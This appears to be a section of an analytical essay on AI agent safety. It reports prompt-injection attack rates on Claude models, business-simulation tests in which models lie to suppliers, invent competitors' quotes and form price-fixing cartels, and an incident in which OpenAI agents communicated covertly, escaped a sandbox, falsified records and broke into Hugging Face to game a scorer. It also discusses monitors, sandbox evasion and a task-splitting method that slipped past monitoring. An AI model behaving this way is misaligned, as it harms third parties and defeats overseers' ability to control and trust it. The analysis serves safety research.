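Anthropic writes that the safeguards bring Opus 4.8 "in line with Opus 4.7". In coding, this is true only when Opus 4.7 has no safeguards. With safeguards on both models, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about five times as often as attacks on Opus 4.7 in coding, and eight times as often in computer use. The safeguards worked far better in web browsing, where Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.7. However, the browsing comparison favours Opus 4.8, because professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models.

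The safeguards were also less effective against persistent attackers. In coding, they cut the success rate of a single attempt on Opus 4.8 by 70%. But the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked fell only from 57.5% to 37.5%, and in computer use the safeguards made no significant difference to that share. A dishonest dealer can rewrite his product page as often as he likes, so the figure for 200 attempts is more relevant to him.

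The outside-safeguard claim holds only if the protected model comes close to the best achievable resistance to attacks. Opus 4.8 with safeguards didn't do so in coding, because the more capable Claude Mythos Preview resisted every attack in the same test without any safeguards when it reasoned first. In web browsing, Opus 4.8 with safeguards did better than Mythos Preview with safeguards, which let 2.4% of attacks through. The claim therefore looks plausible for the browser attacks but wrong for the coding attacks.

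Probes are also only partly an outside safeguard. They leave the model unchanged, but their builders need access to its internal workings and probably have to adjust the probes for each new model. By Parnas's criterion, this is a poor boundary between teams, because one team's design depends on details that another team is likely to change.

Anthropic still considers Opus 4.8 the better compromise in coding, because it less often mistakes harmless text for an attack and interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic gives no figures for these false alarms, so its judgement is hard to check. Suppose, for illustration, that false alarms fell from 5% of harmless pages to 2%, and that one page in a hundred contains an attack. Over 100,000 pages, the protected Opus 4.8 would raise 2,970 fewer false alarms than the protected Opus 4.7 and let about 17 more attacks succeed. Opus 4.8 would then be the better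 choice if a successful attack does the owner less than about 180 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true of a program that sorts recipes, but probably not of one that can transfer all the money out of a bank account.

Opus 4.8 seems more trusting than Opus 4.7 in some kinds of task but not all. In a test of computer use, it refused 82% of harmful requests, compared with 89% for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic thinks it was more willing to start work without considering the task's purpose. But it refused 95% of malicious coding requests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.7.

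Better models can also make an outside safeguard unnecessary. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to every file its coding agent read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. The company has removed the reminder because it no longer measurably improved security for any model in that product.

### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Dishonesty returned in the next models. Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in June. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five runs of the competitive test, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

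In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8 did.

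Despite this, Fable 5 made less money than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, and it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the competitive test. It also refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm. Training could produce this pattern if developers can penalise only what they notice.

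In July, Claude Opus 5 made money again. According to TechFeed, it averaged $11,182 over five runs of the single-player test, the highest score so far. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also invented competitors' quotes. Across all the competitive runs, it broke 11 truces with other agents, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot's Kimi broke one. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but it later moved toward similar arrangements.

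| Model | Result in the single-player test | Conduct that Andon Labs found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 at maximum effort | Deception and price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at maximum effort, $5,787 at high effort | Some price-fixing |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort level | Deception and price-fixing |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Deception and price-fixing |

Anthropic had announced with Opus 4.8 that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If Opus 5 received that training, it improved the model's business skills but didn't keep it ethical. Andon Labs tests finished models, so its results can't show whether the behaviour came from Anthropic restoring some of the old training or from something else.

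Anthropic stated at the release of Opus 5 that it had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. This does not necessarily contradict Andon Labs' findings, because a model can be honest in most situations but dishonest when it competes for money. Li and colleagues found something similar in much smaller agents, whose robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicted their robustness to another.

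Later results weaken the conclusion, suggested by the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, that a company has to choose between honest agents and shrewd ones. Fable 5 was dishonest without being especially successful. According to Distill Intelligence's summary of Andon Labs' work, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive test without deception. In a July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, slightly ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. These models differ in many ways besides their honesty, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate its effect. The results do show that a model can do well in this market without Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

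### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which one agent took another's "GO" as authorisation, involved the opposite problem. OpenAI had meant the agents in its security test to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

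Most agents were stuck on tasks that seemed impossible, and wanted to trick the program that would score their work. They hoped to find clues about the scoring in Hugging Face's systems. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents cooperated well. They divided the work and agreed on signals for asking others to wait and for vetoing plans. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. When agents began impersonating each other, they developed a way to sign their messages. They showed some of each of the four capabilities in Dafoe and colleagues' agenda. Hugging Face had no part in this cooperation, just as customers have no part in a price cartel.

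OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to earlier training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives more detail:

1. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents and share information through an official collaboration tool. In this training, working together is beneficial.
2. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves.
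3. Other agents found the notes, realised that they were not alone, and used the same place to collaborate.
4. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds became much more common, such as passing data to agents that were not supposed to have it.

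Anderson writes that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, played an important role in making them defer to one another. OpenAI's published explanation links the collaboration training only to unauthorised communication. It describes the agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals as a separate pattern and doesn't give a cause. Wijk and colleagues report that one researcher thought collaboration training could explain why agents followed each other's requests, but testing this was outside the scope of their investigation.

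The agents' behaviour fits deference. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. According to SC Media, OpenAI's Eric Wallace told an audience that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. A few refused to take part, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and that none did.

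However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson points out that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it were therefore not a random sample, and they may have followed the group because it offered an excuse for what they were doing anyway. OpenAI also lists the impossible tasks and the unusually large amount of reasoning it allowed as causes. Nobody has compared the model with a copy that lacked the collaboration training.

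Anderson describes similar behaviour in another company's model. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission across separate runs. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, but this is unconfirmed. If it doesn't, agents may discover unauthorised cooperation simply because it helps them succeed, and changing the collaboration training would not be enough to prevent it.

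OpenAI's remedy resembles what Anthropic had just removed. OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it plans to make agents "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". Whether this also makes models dishonest may depend on what the training rewards. Learning to check who authorised an instruction is much narrower than learning to beat business rivals. Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol added a similarly narrow check and barely affected honest users.

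Distrust has other drawbacks. Anderson warns that agents that resist outside influence may become more attached to their current goal, and therefore harder for people to correct. Such agents may also ignore a colleague who is right, as most models did in Anthropic's test with the lone witness.

### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran the test without many of its products' safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later tried some of those safeguards on the same kind of task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case OpenAI tested. OpenAI's current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

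This is encouraging for the outside-safeguard claim, but OpenAI made these estimates after it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The agents also weren't trying to avoid these safeguards. They did work hard to deceive the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, mostly as small experiments. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is why a monitor that reads it would have worked so well, but future agents might be more careful.

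Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a risk when there are many agents. It would have cut the 700 that joined the attack to seven, and a single agent can share a discovery with all the others. But seven agents might never have found each other.

One outside safeguard, a sandbox, was on throughout. This isolated environment was supposed to keep each agent off the internet, but the agents found ways around it. OpenAI concluded that no single control is reliable and that protections should be independent of each other. Chemical plants install a second valve for the same reason, but the backup fails if one attacker can defeat both. Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor agents, preferably one from another family, because copies of the same model may go wrong together.

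Monitoring each agent separately can also fail. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers had used Claude for espionage. They had one copy of Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other copies. Anderson explains that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch harmful tasks divided this way. Jones and colleagues had demonstrated the same weakness a year earlier with pairs of models.

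The division between safety and security work also delayed OpenAI's response. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal system, and the security team closed one route of attack and rebuilt the system. The rebuild erased the messages, but the people leading this work did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built a new board. Engineers at the petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia had likewise treated the first sign of an attack as an equipment fault.

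OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of the models' reasoning to alerts that go to both researchers and security engineers. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
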